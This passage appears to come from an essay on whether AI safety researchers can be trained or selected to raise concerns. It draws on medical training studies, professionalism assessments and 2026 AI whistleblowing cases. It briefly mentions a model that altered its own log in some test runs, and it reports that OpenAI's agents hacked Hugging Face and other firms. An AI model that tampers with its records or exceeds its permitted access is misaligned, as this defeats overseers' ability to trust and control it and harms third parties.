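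Agreed wording, a duty to ask again and a named person to go to next should all still help. But the researcher would do better to ask her manager for a specific check than to ask him or her to agree that the model is dangerous. She also needs to set a date for each step, or the launch may happen while she waits for a reply.

The researcher with 3 odd runs in 200 has four days. On the first morning she writes to her manager: "I'm concerned about three runs in which the model altered its own log. A bug I introduced last week may explain two of them, but I can't explain the third. I'd like two days to fix the bug and repeat the test. Can you let me know by noon?" She reports her own mistake even though it gives him a reason to dismiss the result.

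He replies that three is under the limit and probably noise. That afternoon she goes to see him and says, "You may be right, but I'm uncomfortable recording this as a clean pass when we can't tell yet. What result would persuade you to delay?" Her question is a form of advocacy-inquiry. He might know something she doesn't, for example that customers won't have access to the feature she tested. If he names a number, they will have agreed on how to settle the matter before either knows the answer.

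If he says only that it can wait for the next version, she tells him the next morning, "I think this is a safety issue, and the person approving the release should decide. I'm sending her this half-page summary at eleven. Please correct anything I've got wrong, and add your view." He isn't taken by surprise, and the approver gets both arguments.

If the approver allows the two days, the researcher might manage another 1,000 runs. If none of them showed tampering, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would be 0 to about 0.4%, and the researcher could reasonably drop her objection. Fifteen cases would suggest that the original 1.5% was real. Five would show that the model occasionally tampers with its log, and people who agreed on all the facts could still disagree about whether to release it. If the approver decides to go ahead, the escalation has still worked, because the approver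 knew about the odd runs and the bug when making the decision.

An AI company could rehearse this over several days, with real managers playing the manager. It could include some cases where the anomaly is only a bug, since trainees might otherwise learn to object to everything. The exercise would still not reproduce the later consequences of speaking up, such as a performance review written by a manager who lost two days before a launch because of the researcher's objection.

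## How far the workplace decides what people do

Trainees who rehearse challenging an actor also learn, from the places where they train and work, what usually happens to people who speak up. If the workplace view is right, those places should influence them more than the rehearsal does. Researchers can test this with American doctors, who spend several years in a *residency* (supervised training in one specialty), after which many move elsewhere. This lets researchers compare the influence of where a doctor trained with that of where she works now.

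### The mark a training hospital leaves

Some residency programmes produce obstetricians whose patients do better for years after they graduate. *Evaluating Residency Programs by Whether They Produce Good Doctors* (Asch, 2009) reports a study of 4.9 million births in Florida and New York between 1992 and 2007, delivered by 4,124 obstetricians who had trained in 107 programmes. Asch and his colleagues ranked the programmes by how often their graduates' patients had a major complication, such as a haemorrhage or an infection, after adjusting for differences between the patients and between the doctors. The rate was 10.3% for graduates of the top fifth of programmes and 13.6% for graduates of the bottom fifth, a difference of about one complication in every 30 births.

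Ranking programmes by their results and then comparing the top with the bottom will show a gap even if the programmes differ only by luck. But programmes whose graduates had low rates of one complication generally had low rates of the others too, which luck alone would be unlikely to produce.

Selection is harder to rule out, because the best programmes attract the most talented applicants, who might have become good obstetricians anywhere. Asch's team therefore adjusted for the doctors' scores on licensing exams, which are typically taken near the start of residency. Complete scores were available for 74% of the doctors, and the adjustment left the rankings largely unchanged. So the top programmes probably didn't do better just by admitting people who were good at exams. They may still have picked steadier people at interview, because a written exam is a poor test of whether someone stays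 calm or calls for help in time. Complication rates also depend on manual skill, so the gap between programmes doesn't measure judgment alone.

Asch points out that a patient has no reason to care whether her doctor started out good or became good during training. An AI company that hires from a successful safety programme could take the same attitude. But a funder who wants to double the programme needs to know whether it improves people or selects those who were already good, because the extra places would go to applicants it now rejects.

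Sirovich, Lipner and colleagues (2014), in *The association between residency training and internists' ability to practice conservatively*, came closer to measuring caution. From the 2007 certifying exam for internists, who treat adults without surgery, they selected the questions where the correct answer was the least aggressive option, such as watching and waiting. They compared the scores of 6,639 candidates from 357 residency programmes. They also measured how intensively doctors practised in the region around each programme, using how often doctors saw older patients in the last six months of life.

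To deal with selection, the researchers grouped the programmes into four tiers by their graduates' scores on the rest of the exam, and compared graduates only within each tier. In every tier, graduates from less intensive regions were better at recognizing when to hold back. In the second tier, for example, the average score for this fell from the 75th percentile in the least intensive regions to the 48th in the most intensive.

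Doctors who had merely learned to do less for everyone would also get these questions right, so the researchers looked at questions where the most aggressive option was correct. Graduates from less intensive regions tended to do slightly better on those too, in three of the four tiers. This surprised the team, according to the Geisel School of Medicine's *Residency Training Predicts Physicians’ Ability to Practice Conservatively*. The result suggests that these doctors had become better at telling when to treat aggressively and when to hold back.

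The tiers control for doctors' knowledge but not their temperament. A student who dislikes unnecessary treatment may apply to hospitals where doctors share her view. The results are also exam answers, which are the second rung of evidence. If training in these regions did teach the doctors to hold back, it was probably mostly through the hidden curriculum, as residents saw which tests senior doctors ordered and which they skipped.

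### What doctors do after they move

Candice Chen and colleagues tested whether doctors take such habits with them by examining records of what primary care doctors spent on patients covered by Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people. George Washington University's *Doctors Trained in Higher Expenditure Regions Continue to Spend More* (2014) reports that doctors who trained in high-spending regions went on spending more even after moving to regions where other doctors spent less.

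The American Medical Association's *Residency location affects physicians' spending patterns* reports on a study of 2,851 doctors. Among those working in high-spending regions, doctors who had also trained in such a region spent $9,482 a year per patient, nearly $2,000 more than those who had trained in low-spending ones. Extra spending isn't always bad judgment, but the result suggests that training can keep influencing conduct in a new workplace.

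The influence of the training region seems to fade. The spending gap between doctors trained in the highest-spending and lowest-spending regions was as large as 29% in the first seven years after residency, but was not statistically significant after 16 years. Chen's team compared doctors at different career stages rather than following the same doctors over time, so the older doctors may have trained when regions differed less.

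*Association of Regional Practice Environment Intensity and the Ability of Internists* (Weng, Van Parys and colleagues, 2020) compares the same internists' scores on the 2002 certifying exam and on a second exam about a decade later, again using the questions where holding back was correct. Of these doctors, 2,714 had moved to a new region after residency. Among movers with the same initial score, those who went to the regions with the most intensive practice scored 0.22 standard deviations lower on the second exam than those who went to the least intensive, roughly the difference between the 44th percentile and the 53rd.

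This fits the workplace view's prediction that people move toward what their new surroundings reward. But the doctors' earlier scores mattered more. After adjusting for the doctors' characteristics and type of practice, Weng and colleagues estimated that each extra standard deviation on the first exam predicted an extra 0.30 on the second. Doctors at the 90th and 10th percentiles of the first exam are about 2.6 standard deviations apart, so

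2.6 × 0.30 = 0.78 standard deviations

is the gap we would expect between them ten years later. The equivalent gap between regions at the 90th and 10th percentiles of intensity was 0.18. By this measure, what doctors brought with them counted about four times as much as where they went.

The comparison probably understates the effect of the workplace, because a region contains many hospitals and practices, some much more cautious than average. People who are good at exams also tend to stay good at them. The doctors chose where to move, so some may have picked regions that suited habits they were already developing.

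Obstetricians seem to differ from one another in lasting ways too. Epstein, Nicholson and Asch (2013) found in *The Production of and Market for New Physicians' Skill* that obstetricians' complication rates fall steadily with experience, but that performance in the first year of practice explains most of the later differences between them. The workplace may still explain some of these differences, because an obstetrician who stays at her first hospital keeps the same colleagues and equipment.

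*The Evolution of Physician Practice Styles* (2018), by the economist David Molitor, gives more support to the workplace view. Molitor studied how cardiologists' treatment decisions changed when they moved, and concluded that their own styles explained only a small share of the differences between areas. One possible reason for the contrast is that the workplace has more control over what people do than over what they know they should do. A doctor taking an exam can choose any answer, but a cardiologist can't do a procedure without a room, a team and a hospital that wants it done.

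A medical residency lasts at least three years, and its effects may still wear off. An AI safety fellowship lasts only a few months, so its effects are unlikely to be more lasting. A researcher's first job may be more like a residency, because she spends years there seeing which results senior colleagues recheck.

### Why a better team can report more errors

People often decide whether to speak up by considering the few colleagues who will hear them. In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, Edmondson (1999) defined *psychological safety* as a team's shared belief that its members can take risks with one another, such as admitting a mistake or asking a question that might sound stupid. She studied 51 teams at a manufacturing company and found that teams with more psychological safety did more to learn from their work, for example by seeking feedback and discussing errors.

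Edmondson's interest in the subject came partly from an unexpected result, reported in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996). She had expected hospital units with better leadership and relationships to make fewer medication errors. But across eight units, detected error rates were higher where staff thought more highly of their nurse manager and their unit. Sicker patients didn't explain the difference. She concluded that the number of detected errors depends on both how many errors people make and how willing they are to report them.

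A count of reported errors can be misleading. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a unit with a harsh manager makes 20 errors a month and its staff report 30% of them, while a unit with an open manager makes 15 and its staff report 80%. The harsh manager's unit would have 6 errors on record and the open manager's unit 12, so the open manager's unit would look twice as dangerous even though it made a quarter fewer errors.

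Edmondson had no independent count of the errors that staff had hidden, so she couldn't confirm her explanation directly. She had a second researcher, who didn't know the error rates or the survey results, interview the nurses and observe each unit. He found that staff discussed mistakes openly in some units and kept quiet in others, and that the nurse managers strongly influenced this. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* reports that managers of the open units often wore scrubs and discussed their own mistakes with staff. In the punitive units, managers tended to wear business suits, and one nurse who had made an error said, "I was made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad." Eight units is a very small sample, but the observations make Edmondson's explanation more plausible than the idea that good managers cause errors.

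An AI company that trains its researchers to report their own mistakes should expect to record more of them. An executive who took the rise as a sign of carelessness might punish the teams that had improved most. To find out whether researchers were making more mistakes or only reporting more, the company could have someone recheck a random sample of finished safety tests, because finding errors that way doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to admit them.

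These studies show that open teams report more, but not that openness is the cause. Teams that perform well may feel safe because they have less to hide. In a randomised trial at a global healthcare company, described in *Fostering Psychological Safety in Teams*, Castro, Englmaier and Guadalupe encouraged managers to hold regular one-to-one meetings and varied what the meetings were about. Meetings that focused on employees' psychological needs increased psychological safety, which is better evidence that managers can change how safe people feel. But psychological safety is a belief, and a person can hold it without ever having anything difficult to report.

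Feeling safe may not be enough if people have no time. Anita Tucker, working with Edmondson, observed 26 nurses at nine hospitals recommended for excellent nursing. Each nurse ran into a problem, such as missing equipment or a missing drug, about once an hour. In 93% of cases the nurses found a quick fix, such as borrowing supplies from the next unit, and carried on. They did something about the cause in only 7% of cases, even counting those where they merely mentioned the problem to someone who might be able to help. The nurses were experienced and dedicated, but they were barely keeping up with their work, and their colleagues thought it rude to bother busy people.

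AI researchers use quick fixes too. Someone whose safety test keeps crashing on one kind of input can remove those inputs and finish the run by the deadline. She may intend to tell the person who maintains the test, and feel comfortable doing so, but not get to it because she has three more runs to start that afternoon.

### Engineers who see a risk but can't act on it

The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) describes in-depth interviews with AI and software engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research organisations. The engineers readily identified problems such as inaccurate outputs and unfair automated decisions. Many also described safeguards that they wanted to add but felt they couldn't, and they blamed deadlines, box-ticking compliance and rewards for speed over rigour.

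The researchers call this "ethical awareness without ethical agency". In the earlier example, this would be someone who noticed the three odd runs and judged them correctly but could not get two days to check them. A course in noticing and judging would be of little use to her.

Alessia Vlasceanu, who led the study, concludes that training individual engineers harder won't make the difference. The interviews can't establish this, because she didn't compare trained engineers with untrained ones and people have reasons to blame their employer for their own inaction. An engineer is unlikely to tell an interviewer that she foresaw an unfair decision and didn't care. The university's announcement also doesn't include the number of interviewees, and engineers at a bank or a chip manufacturer may work under very different conditions from researchers at a leading AI company. Vlasceanu's team plans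 a larger survey.

In earlier interviews, published as *Dislocated accountabilities in the AI supply chain* (2023), David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus found that AI engineers often didn't think it was their job to answer the questions in ethics guidelines. Engineers build AI systems from many existing parts, and each can assume that a problem belongs to whoever made the parts they use or whoever will use what they build. If they do, the division of labor affects what they think they are responsible for, as well as whether they can do anything about it.

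Sanna Ali and colleagues, in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), interviewed people whose job was to bring ethics into technology companies' products. Although their employers had formally asked them to raise concerns, they struggled to get attention in organisations focused on launches and numerical targets, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they depended on. People who raised ethical issues took on considerable personal risk. An official role evidently doesn't remove the risk of speaking up, as Kroll and colleagues argued about the appointed critic.

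### What companies promise

AI companies have only recently begun to publish their rules for raising concerns. In mid-2025, campaigners for whistleblowers found that five of six leading AI companies did not publish their whistleblowing policies. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lists AI safety concerns as something staff can report and treats retaliation as misconduct. It also asks people to report a concern even if they aren't sure it counts as misconduct.

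That last instruction could help a lot. Uncertainty about the issue was one of the things that most often held back the Boston anesthesiologists, and a researcher with three odd runs would be uncertain too. A rule that covered only proven wrongdoing would give her no reason to report the runs until she had proof, and by then she would no longer need to.

Staff also have reasons to doubt such promises. The Information reports that several AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic among them, have lobbied against bills that would protect whistleblowers, on the grounds that trade secrets could leak. Until 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to promise not to criticise it if they wanted to keep the equity they had already earned. The EU's AI Act and SB 53, a California law on advanced AI, now require some protections for people who report problems at AI companies.

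A researcher can learn from a written policy whom to contact and what her employer has promised. She will probably learn more about whether to believe those promises from what happens to the next colleague who uses the policy.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents hacked into several companies, most seriously Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and software. OpenAI let two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records of that attack. It then dismissed three of its safety researchers, in a dispute that became public in October. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) sets out both sides.

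The three researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, say that OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. Balesni, who helped investigate the attack, says OpenAI told him that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing any of the company's intellectual property. Korbak, the technical contact for the outside investigation, says OpenAI told him only that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and gave him nothing in writing. Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She says she had once needed this access for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it afterwards.

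OpenAI says the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, that they did so more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo, one of its research leaders wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns," and strongly endorsed the researchers' recommendations, which included continuing to work with outside safety groups.

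The public statements don't settle who is right. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employer can enforce a genuine rule more strictly against someone it finds troublesome. The three researchers warned that their dismissals were already having a chilling effect. Even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate, colleagues may talk less to outside evaluators if they conclude that doing so is dangerous. OpenAI could reduce that risk by letting someone independent examine the evidence and publish a conclusion.

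Other AI staff had already spoken up that summer in a safer way. In July, after the attack on Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter calling for slower development of the most advanced AI so that safety work could catch up. Fortune (2026) reports more than 1,300 signatories, including senior researchers at OpenAI and Meta. A group letter is safer because a company can't easily dismiss hundreds of people for signing it, while one person who asks for a slowdown may look like a crank.

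The letter gives the workplace view some support. Most of the signatories presumably had much the same character in June, and what changed was that a serious incident had occurred and they could speak together. But the incident may also have persuaded some of them for the first time that development was moving too fast, in which case they had not been keeping quiet about a concern they already held.

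Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September with dire warnings about where AI was heading, and NPR reports that the Hugging Face attack contributed to his decision. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

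A resignation can attract more attention than a memo, but the person who resigns can no longer recheck a test or refuse to approve a release.

These events show that some AI researchers will speak up when they could lose their jobs for it. We can infer very little from them about how common this is, because we know who signed, resigned or disputed their dismissal, but not how many colleagues had the same worries and kept quiet.

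### Counting the people who speak up

Better-documented cases from other industries have the same gap. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases sampled at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers, dating from 1978 to 2020 and covering 15 industries. Employers retaliated in 57–67% of the cases, and whistleblowing harmed the person's career in 43–57%. The ranges reflect missing information. For example, 13 people clearly suffered career harm, and up to four more may have.

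Only 13% of the 30 whistleblowers sought anonymity, but that doesn't show that whistleblowers usually prefer to give their names. The sample came from lists of notable whistleblowers, and people get onto such lists partly because journalists know who they are. Even if the lists were representative, a sample of 30 would give a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 31%.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders who raise concerns, published 22 AI and technology cases in 2026. Of these, 16 (73%) involved people who had spoken to journalists anonymously, compared with 13% in Beri and Baker. The gap may reflect greater fear in AI companies, but AIWI also looked for anonymous reports in the press, which Beri and Baker did not. Neither figure is an estimate of how AI staff in general behave.

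The retaliation rates are also hard to apply to AI researchers. Retaliation makes a case more newsworthy, so it may be overrepresented in lists of famous cases. But Beri and Baker included only people whose reports succeeded, which leaves out anyone whose employer forced them out before anyone listened. These biases work in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

The consequences of speaking out can vary greatly. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he risked about $2 million in equity, 85% of his family's net worth, by declining to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Lukasz Krupski reported safety concerns at Tesla, won two legal cases and received about £10,000, but AIWI says he remains unemployed. Shane Jones went public with his concerns about Microsoft's image generator and still works at the company.

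In Beri and Baker's sample, half of the whistleblowers made their first report inside the organisation, but at least 83% made their last report to someone outside it. This suggests that many people escalate because the first response disappoints them, a possibility the GMC's steps for doctors allow for. It also means that outsiders mostly hear about the internal channels that failed, because when a researcher raises a doubt and her manager delays the launch, the episode doesn't become a case study.

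A survey of staff could pick up some of those successes. AIWI has designed one with Coventry University for employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The questions cover concerns they could raise, what stops them and how their companies evaluate concerns. AIWI was still collecting answers in mid-2026 and does not appear to have published any results.

Even a good response to the survey would leave open the main question of whether the same kind of person speaks up more at one company than at another, because participants don't have to name their employer and AIWI has promised not to compare companies. Those choices should make people more willing to answer. Still, people with a grievance may be especially keen to take part, while people who fear their employer may avoid even an anonymous survey.

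### Different people under the same conditions

Supporters of the teaching and selection views can point out that colleagues often respond differently to the same situation, which shouldn't happen if the workplace explains everything. In the Boston simulation, every anesthesiologist faced the same scripted mistake by a colleague, and only a quarter spoke up to him. At OpenAI, many people must have known about the requirement not to criticise the company before Kokotajlo made it public.

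Outside a simulation, though, colleagues rarely face the same situation. Edmondson found large differences between units of a single hospital, so one researcher at an AI company may have a manager who welcomes bad news while another has a manager who resents it. Their private circumstances differ too. Someone with savings can take a risk that would be reckless for a colleague whose visa depends on her job. An observer who ignored these differences would mistake some of them for differences in character.

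Even when colleagues do work under equal conditions, differences in their behavior don't show that the workplace is unimportant. Suppose that 40 of 100 researchers at one company would speak up about a doubtful test, and 10 of 100 at another. The employer explains only about 12% of the variation between individuals in whether they speak up, but four times as many would do so at the first company as at the second.

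This may be why both sides can find support in the same evidence. Weng and colleagues' data suggest that doctors' earlier scores predict their later scores much better than their region does, but a modest shift in everyone's conduct can still matter a great deal to an organisation with thousands of employees.

A company also doesn't need everyone to speak up. Suppose five researchers at each company independently notice the same problem. At the first company, the chance that at least one of them raises it is

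1 − 0.6⁵ = 92%

while at the second it is only 41%. The second company could improve its chances by changing its culture, but it could also replace one of the five with someone who speaks up 80% of the time, whatever her colleagues do. That would raise the chance from 41% to 87%, nearly as high as at the first company.

The calculation favors the selection view because it assumes that people decide independently. Each of the five may instead wait for someone else to speak first, or assume that a colleague already has. The company also has to keep the outspoken researcher. If it dismisses her after she raises a second warning, or she resigns because she is tired of being told that it's probably noise, the chance falls back to 41% at best, since the other four may be less willing to speak after seeing what happened to her.

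## Whether such judgment can be measured

To hire that outspoken researcher, the second company would first have to recognize her. It would need a test or rating that gives consistent results (*reliability*) and predicts what she will do later (*predictive validity*). Anyone evaluating a course also needs a measure that changes when people's judgment improves. Medical educators have spent more than thirty years developing tools to rate trainees' honesty, responsibility and conduct, and their results suggest how hard it would be to measure judgment in AI researchers.

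### Many instruments, little evidence

Li, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Assessing medical professionalism*, found 74 instruments in 80 studies, rated them against a standard checklist, and recommended three. Two are questionnaires in which nurses or nursing students rate themselves, and in the third, medical students rate their teachers. In none of the three does someone else rate a trainee's behavior.

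Even these three didn't have to predict anyone's conduct to be recommended. An instrument could qualify if, for example, people's answers to its questions were consistent with one another and grouped together as its designers expected. Li and colleagues concluded that very few of the 74 were good enough to support decisions about individuals.

The review also offers little support for using such instruments to test a course. Only one of the 80 studies checked whether an instrument could detect change over time, and none analysed measurement error, which indicates how much a score can vary by chance.

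*Assessing Professionalism in Medicine*, a later review by Tay, Ng and colleagues (2020), covered 74 studies and looked mainly at what the assessments included. Programmes that used the same official American definition of professionalism measured quite different things. One assessed the culture among surgeons, while another concentrated on whether residents took part in hospital lectures and sponsored conferences. Tay and colleagues think assessments should vary with the specialty, the country and the trainee's stage. That is reasonable, but lecture attendance is a poor measure of honesty. An AI company could make the same mistake by judging its researchers on how many safety seminars they attend.

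### How many times someone has to watch

The Professionalism Mini-Evaluation Exercise, or P-MEX, is one of the better-known instruments. A senior doctor watches a trainee work for about 20 minutes, rates 24 kinds of behavior from 1 to 4, and gives five minutes of feedback. Amirhajlou, Bidari and colleagues tried it in four Iranian teaching hospitals, where 22 senior doctors completed 383 forms on 90 residents (*Validity, reliability and acceptability of Professionalism Mini-Evaluation Exercise (P-MEX) for emergency medicine*, 2019).

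The reported reliability for 14 occasions is 0.81, on a scale from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (perfectly repeatable scores). This figure is a projection, because the average resident had about four assessments and nobody had more than 11.

The Spearman–Brown formula shows how reliability grows as observations accumulate. If one occasion has reliability *r*, the average of *k* occasions has reliability

*R* = *kr* ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

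Working backward from 0.81 gives the reliability of a single occasion:

*r* = 0.81 ÷ (14 − 13 × 0.81) = 0.23

So less than a quarter of the variation in scores from one occasion reflects lasting differences between residents. The rest comes from the patient, the assessor, the day and chance. It would take about 30 occasions to reach a reliability of 0.90, a common target for important decisions about individuals.

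| Occasions | Reliability | Chance that the better of two residents gets the higher score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 66% |
| 4 | 0.55 | 77% |
| 14 | 0.81 | 86% |
| 30 | 0.90 | 90% |

The last column assumes bell curves and two residents picked at random. With a single observation of each, an assessor would rank them in the wrong order about a third of the time.

A reliability of 0.23 is low but above zero, so something about the residents persisted from one occasion to the next, which gives the selection view a little support. But what persisted may have been their reputations. About three-quarters of the residents who answered a questionnaire thought that assessors' existing opinions had affected the scores, and about four in five thought the same of their relationship with the assessor. If every assessor has heard that a resident is difficult, their ratings will agree, and reliability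 will rise without anyone having measured her conduct, even if they watch her 30 times.

The senior doctors who assessed the residents' professionalism were lenient too, partly because they had to go on working with the residents. The average score was 3.32 out of 4. Only 12% of the forms included written feedback, and assessors said they worried that criticism would upset residents or make them defensive.

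Some habits of AI researchers are harder to measure because there are fewer occasions to observe them. A researcher who writes a test report every week gives her employer 30 chances to check her candor in about seven months. But she escalates concerns too rarely for anyone to observe it 30 times in real work.

Comparing groups is easier than judging individuals because much of the noise averages out. But an unreliable measure still makes any improvement look smaller. If a course improved people's true conduct by half a standard deviation, a single P-MEX-style observation of each person would show a gain of only about 0.24 standard deviations. Detecting the improvement would take roughly four times as many people as with a perfect measure.

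### A bad record and a doctor's later career

*Disciplinary Action by Medical Boards and Prior Behavior in Medical School* (Papadakis, Teherani and colleagues, 2005) provides the best-known evidence that early conduct predicts later conduct. The researchers identified 235 graduates of three American medical schools whom state medical boards had disciplined between 1990 and 2003. They compared each with about two doctors who had no disciplinary record and had graduated from the same school within a year of them. Reviewers searched all the doctors' student files for signs of unprofessional behavior without knowing which doctors the boards had disciplined.

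They found such behavior in the files of 39.1% of the disciplined doctors and 19.2% of the others. After adjustment for grades, admission-test scores, sex and specialty, the odds ratio was 3.0 (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 4.8). Poor grades and low admission-test scores also predicted discipline, but less strongly. The average age at discipline was 44, so some of what leads to discipline is already visible in doctors' twenties.

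This doesn't mean a school should expel students with bad files. In the study, about half the doctors with such a file (92 of 182) had faced discipline, but that share is high only because Papadakis and colleagues deliberately filled a third of their sample with disciplined doctors. The national rate of discipline they give is only 0.3%, taken from the boards' summary for 2003.

Suppose that boards discipline 1% of doctors at some point in their careers. This is an assumption, since the annual rate doesn't show how many different doctors face discipline over a lifetime. Among 10,000 doctors, 100 would then face discipline, and 39 of them would have a bad student file. So would about 1,901 of the other 9,900. The share of doctors with a bad file who ever face discipline would be

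39 ÷ (39 + 1,901) = 2%

A school that expelled all 1,940 students with a bad record would remove about 49 who would never face discipline as doctors for each one who would. A bad record does help predict discipline, because the risk for students without one would be about 0.8%. If the true lifetime rate of discipline were 3%, the share of expelled students who would later be disciplined would rise only to about 6%. A bad record could justify extra supervision, but it is far too weak a predictor to justify ending someone's career.

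A stricter criterion is right more often about the students it flags, but it misses more of those who are later disciplined. Papadakis and colleagues counted a student as severely irresponsible if the student's file contained at least three terms indicating irresponsibility, such as unreliable attendance at clinic. This was true of 20 disciplined doctors and only 4 of the others. At the same assumed rate of 1%, about 9% of students with such a file would later face discipline, though this estimate is unreliable because it depends on those four doctors. The criterion would also identify fewer than one in eleven of the doctors whom boards eventually discipline.

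Medical boards also punish things that have little to do with speaking up. Misuse of drugs or alcohol was the most common violation in the study, and its list of violations has no separate category for failing to raise a concern about someone else. The files may also count against people who do raise concerns. Argumentativeness was one of the signs of a "diminished capacity for self-improvement", which was among the stronger predictors of discipline. Some argumentative students can't take criticism, but others may have been right about the patient. A manager's notes on an AI researcher who keeps questioning a launch could be ambiguous in the same way.

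Krupat, Dienstag and colleagues (2020), in *Do professionalism lapses in medical school predict problems in residency*, looked at more common problems that appear sooner. They compared graduates who had gone before a medical school review board over their professionalism with similar graduates who had not. Those who had been reviewed were more likely to face disciplinary review or need remediation or counseling during residency, and later more likely to face lawsuits or sanctions. This makes it less likely that the earlier result was peculiar to three schools or to very serious misconduct. But a student who reaches a review board has already done something that worried her teachers. An AI company interviewing a stranger has no record of such behavior, and for most applicants no such record would exist.

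### Tests with written dilemmas

A *situational judgment test* describes a difficult situation at work and asks which responses are best. A medical student might read that a colleague has arrived smelling of alcohol, then rank five things she could do. The test's designers score her ranking against experts' views. Such tests are cheap, and thousands of people can take the same one.

*Situational judgement test validity for selection* (Webster, Paton and colleagues, 2020) pooled studies of these tests in medical selection and found an average correlation of 0.32 with later measures of how people deal with others at work. This is close to the 0.3 assumed in the earlier arithmetic on selection, so that assumption wasn't unreasonable. But some of the qualities that make someone pleasant to work with may also make her less willing to challenge a colleague.

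Results for misconduct are more mixed. In *Situational judgement test performance and subsequent misconduct in medical students* (2022), Tiffin, Sanger and colleagues followed 6,910 British students and found that scores on a national admissions test modestly predicted later disciplinary action, but no cutoff score separated safe applicants from risky ones.

*Situational judgement testing at different stages of undergraduate medical training* (Sahota, Tiffin and colleagues, 2025) compared three tests taken by the same 705 students at Nottingham. About 65 of them had at least one recorded lapse in professionalism during medical school. In the table, an odds ratio below 1 means students with higher scores had fewer lapses.

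| Test | When students took it | Reported reliability | Odds ratio for each extra standard deviation | After adjusting for academic and cognitive scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National admissions test | On applying | 0.81–0.86 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Nottingham's own test | End of second year | 0.52–0.54 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| National job-allocation test | Near graduation | 0.84–0.85 | 0.66 | 0.77 |

Nottingham's test and the job-allocation test both had a statistically significant relationship with lapses before the adjustment, but only Nottingham's did after it. A student who scored one standard deviation below average on Nottingham's test had about a 13% chance of a lapse, compared with about 6% for a student who scored one standard deviation above average.

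Nottingham's test had the lowest reliability of the three but the strongest link with conduct. Reliability in this table means how closely a test's questions agree with one another, a measure that may not suit a test covering many different situations. Sahota and colleagues think the Nottingham test did well because it closely followed what the school taught about professionalism and depended less on general cognitive ability. An AI company might therefore learn more from dilemmas based on its own release process than from a polished general test of integrity.

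Some of these results are not strictly predictions, because Sahota and colleagues counted lapses from any stage of medical school, and some of those must have happened before the students took the later tests. A student who has already been in trouble may answer differently because of it. A company choosing among applicants is in the same position as a medical school using the admissions test, which performed worst.

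*PREview scores and applicant conduct indicators* (Royal, Carpentieri and colleagues, 2026) examined American admissions data on more than 77,000 applicants who had taken PREview, a situational judgment test scored from 1 to 9. The 124 applicants under investigation during the application process scored 1.48 points lower than academically similar applicants, or about 0.74 standard deviations. Such investigations often concern false statements or failures to disclose something, so this is one of the few results that bear on candor.

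Applicants whose colleges had taken action against them scored only 0.34 points lower. Royal and colleagues, who work for the association that owns the test, think this contrast suggests that PREview measures current readiness rather than old mistakes. They may be right, since a prank at 18 is a poor guide to how someone will behave as a doctor. But the weak link with past misconduct doesn't support the selection view. An earlier national analysis they cite is more encouraging because it found that PREview scores predicted dismissal from medical school for non-academic reasons.

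### Coaching and faking

Sahota and colleagues cite research in which coaching and practice raised scores on these tests by about half a standard deviation. That is a larger gain than research-ethics courses typically produced on tests of moral reasoning or moral judgment. An AI safety programme could therefore report an impressive gain after doing little more than teaching people how the test works.

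Coaching does little damage to a test's predictions if it raises every coached applicant's score by the same amount. If everyone gained half a standard deviation, their ranking wouldn't change. If a random half of the applicants gained that much, a correlation of 0.30 with later conduct would fall only to about 0.29. In the Nottingham study, the admissions test had an odds ratio of 0.72 among students who took it in its first year and 0.91 among later ones. Sahota and colleagues suggest that applicants had become familiar with the test. An equal boost for everyone who practised couldn't explain so large a change, but practice could if it taught careless and careful applicants to give the same answers. The difference could also be due to chance, since few students had lapses.

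Faking is a separate problem, and how easy it is depends on the question. A correct answer to "What should the student do?" shows that the test-taker knows what is right, but she can easily fake her answer to "What would you do?" because it is a prediction about herself. In *Integrity situational judgement test for medical school selection*, de Leng, Stegers-Jager and colleagues (2018) observe that it remains unclear exactly what these tests measure, even though many schools use them.

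Some British medical educators count what students do instead of asking them hypothetical questions. The Conscientiousness Index gives students points for routine duties, such as attending compulsory sessions and handing in forms on time. Sahota and colleagues report that earlier research linked markers of conscientiousness with scores on the national job-allocation test. This is modest evidence, because it links the markers to another test score rather than to how doctors treat patients. The index does have the advantage that the easiest way for students to appear punctual is to arrive on time.

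An AI company could track how often researchers keep complete test logs and list their own software changes. This would measure diligence fairly well, and candor in part. It wouldn't show whether a researcher can recognize a dangerous result, since someone can complete every record on time without questioning what is in it.

### What people say they would do

People can also sincerely give wrong answers about themselves. Piero Bocchiaro, Philip Zimbardo and Paul Van Lange tested this at a university in Amsterdam in *To Defy or Not to Defy* (2012). An experimenter told each student about a sensory deprivation study in which earlier participants had panicked and some had hallucinated. He said he wanted to repeat it with students, and asked the student to write an enthusiastic statement persuading friends to take part, without mentioning the bad effects. He then left the room. The student could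 write the statement, refuse, or report the study to the university's research committee by putting a form in a mailbox, anonymously if they wished.

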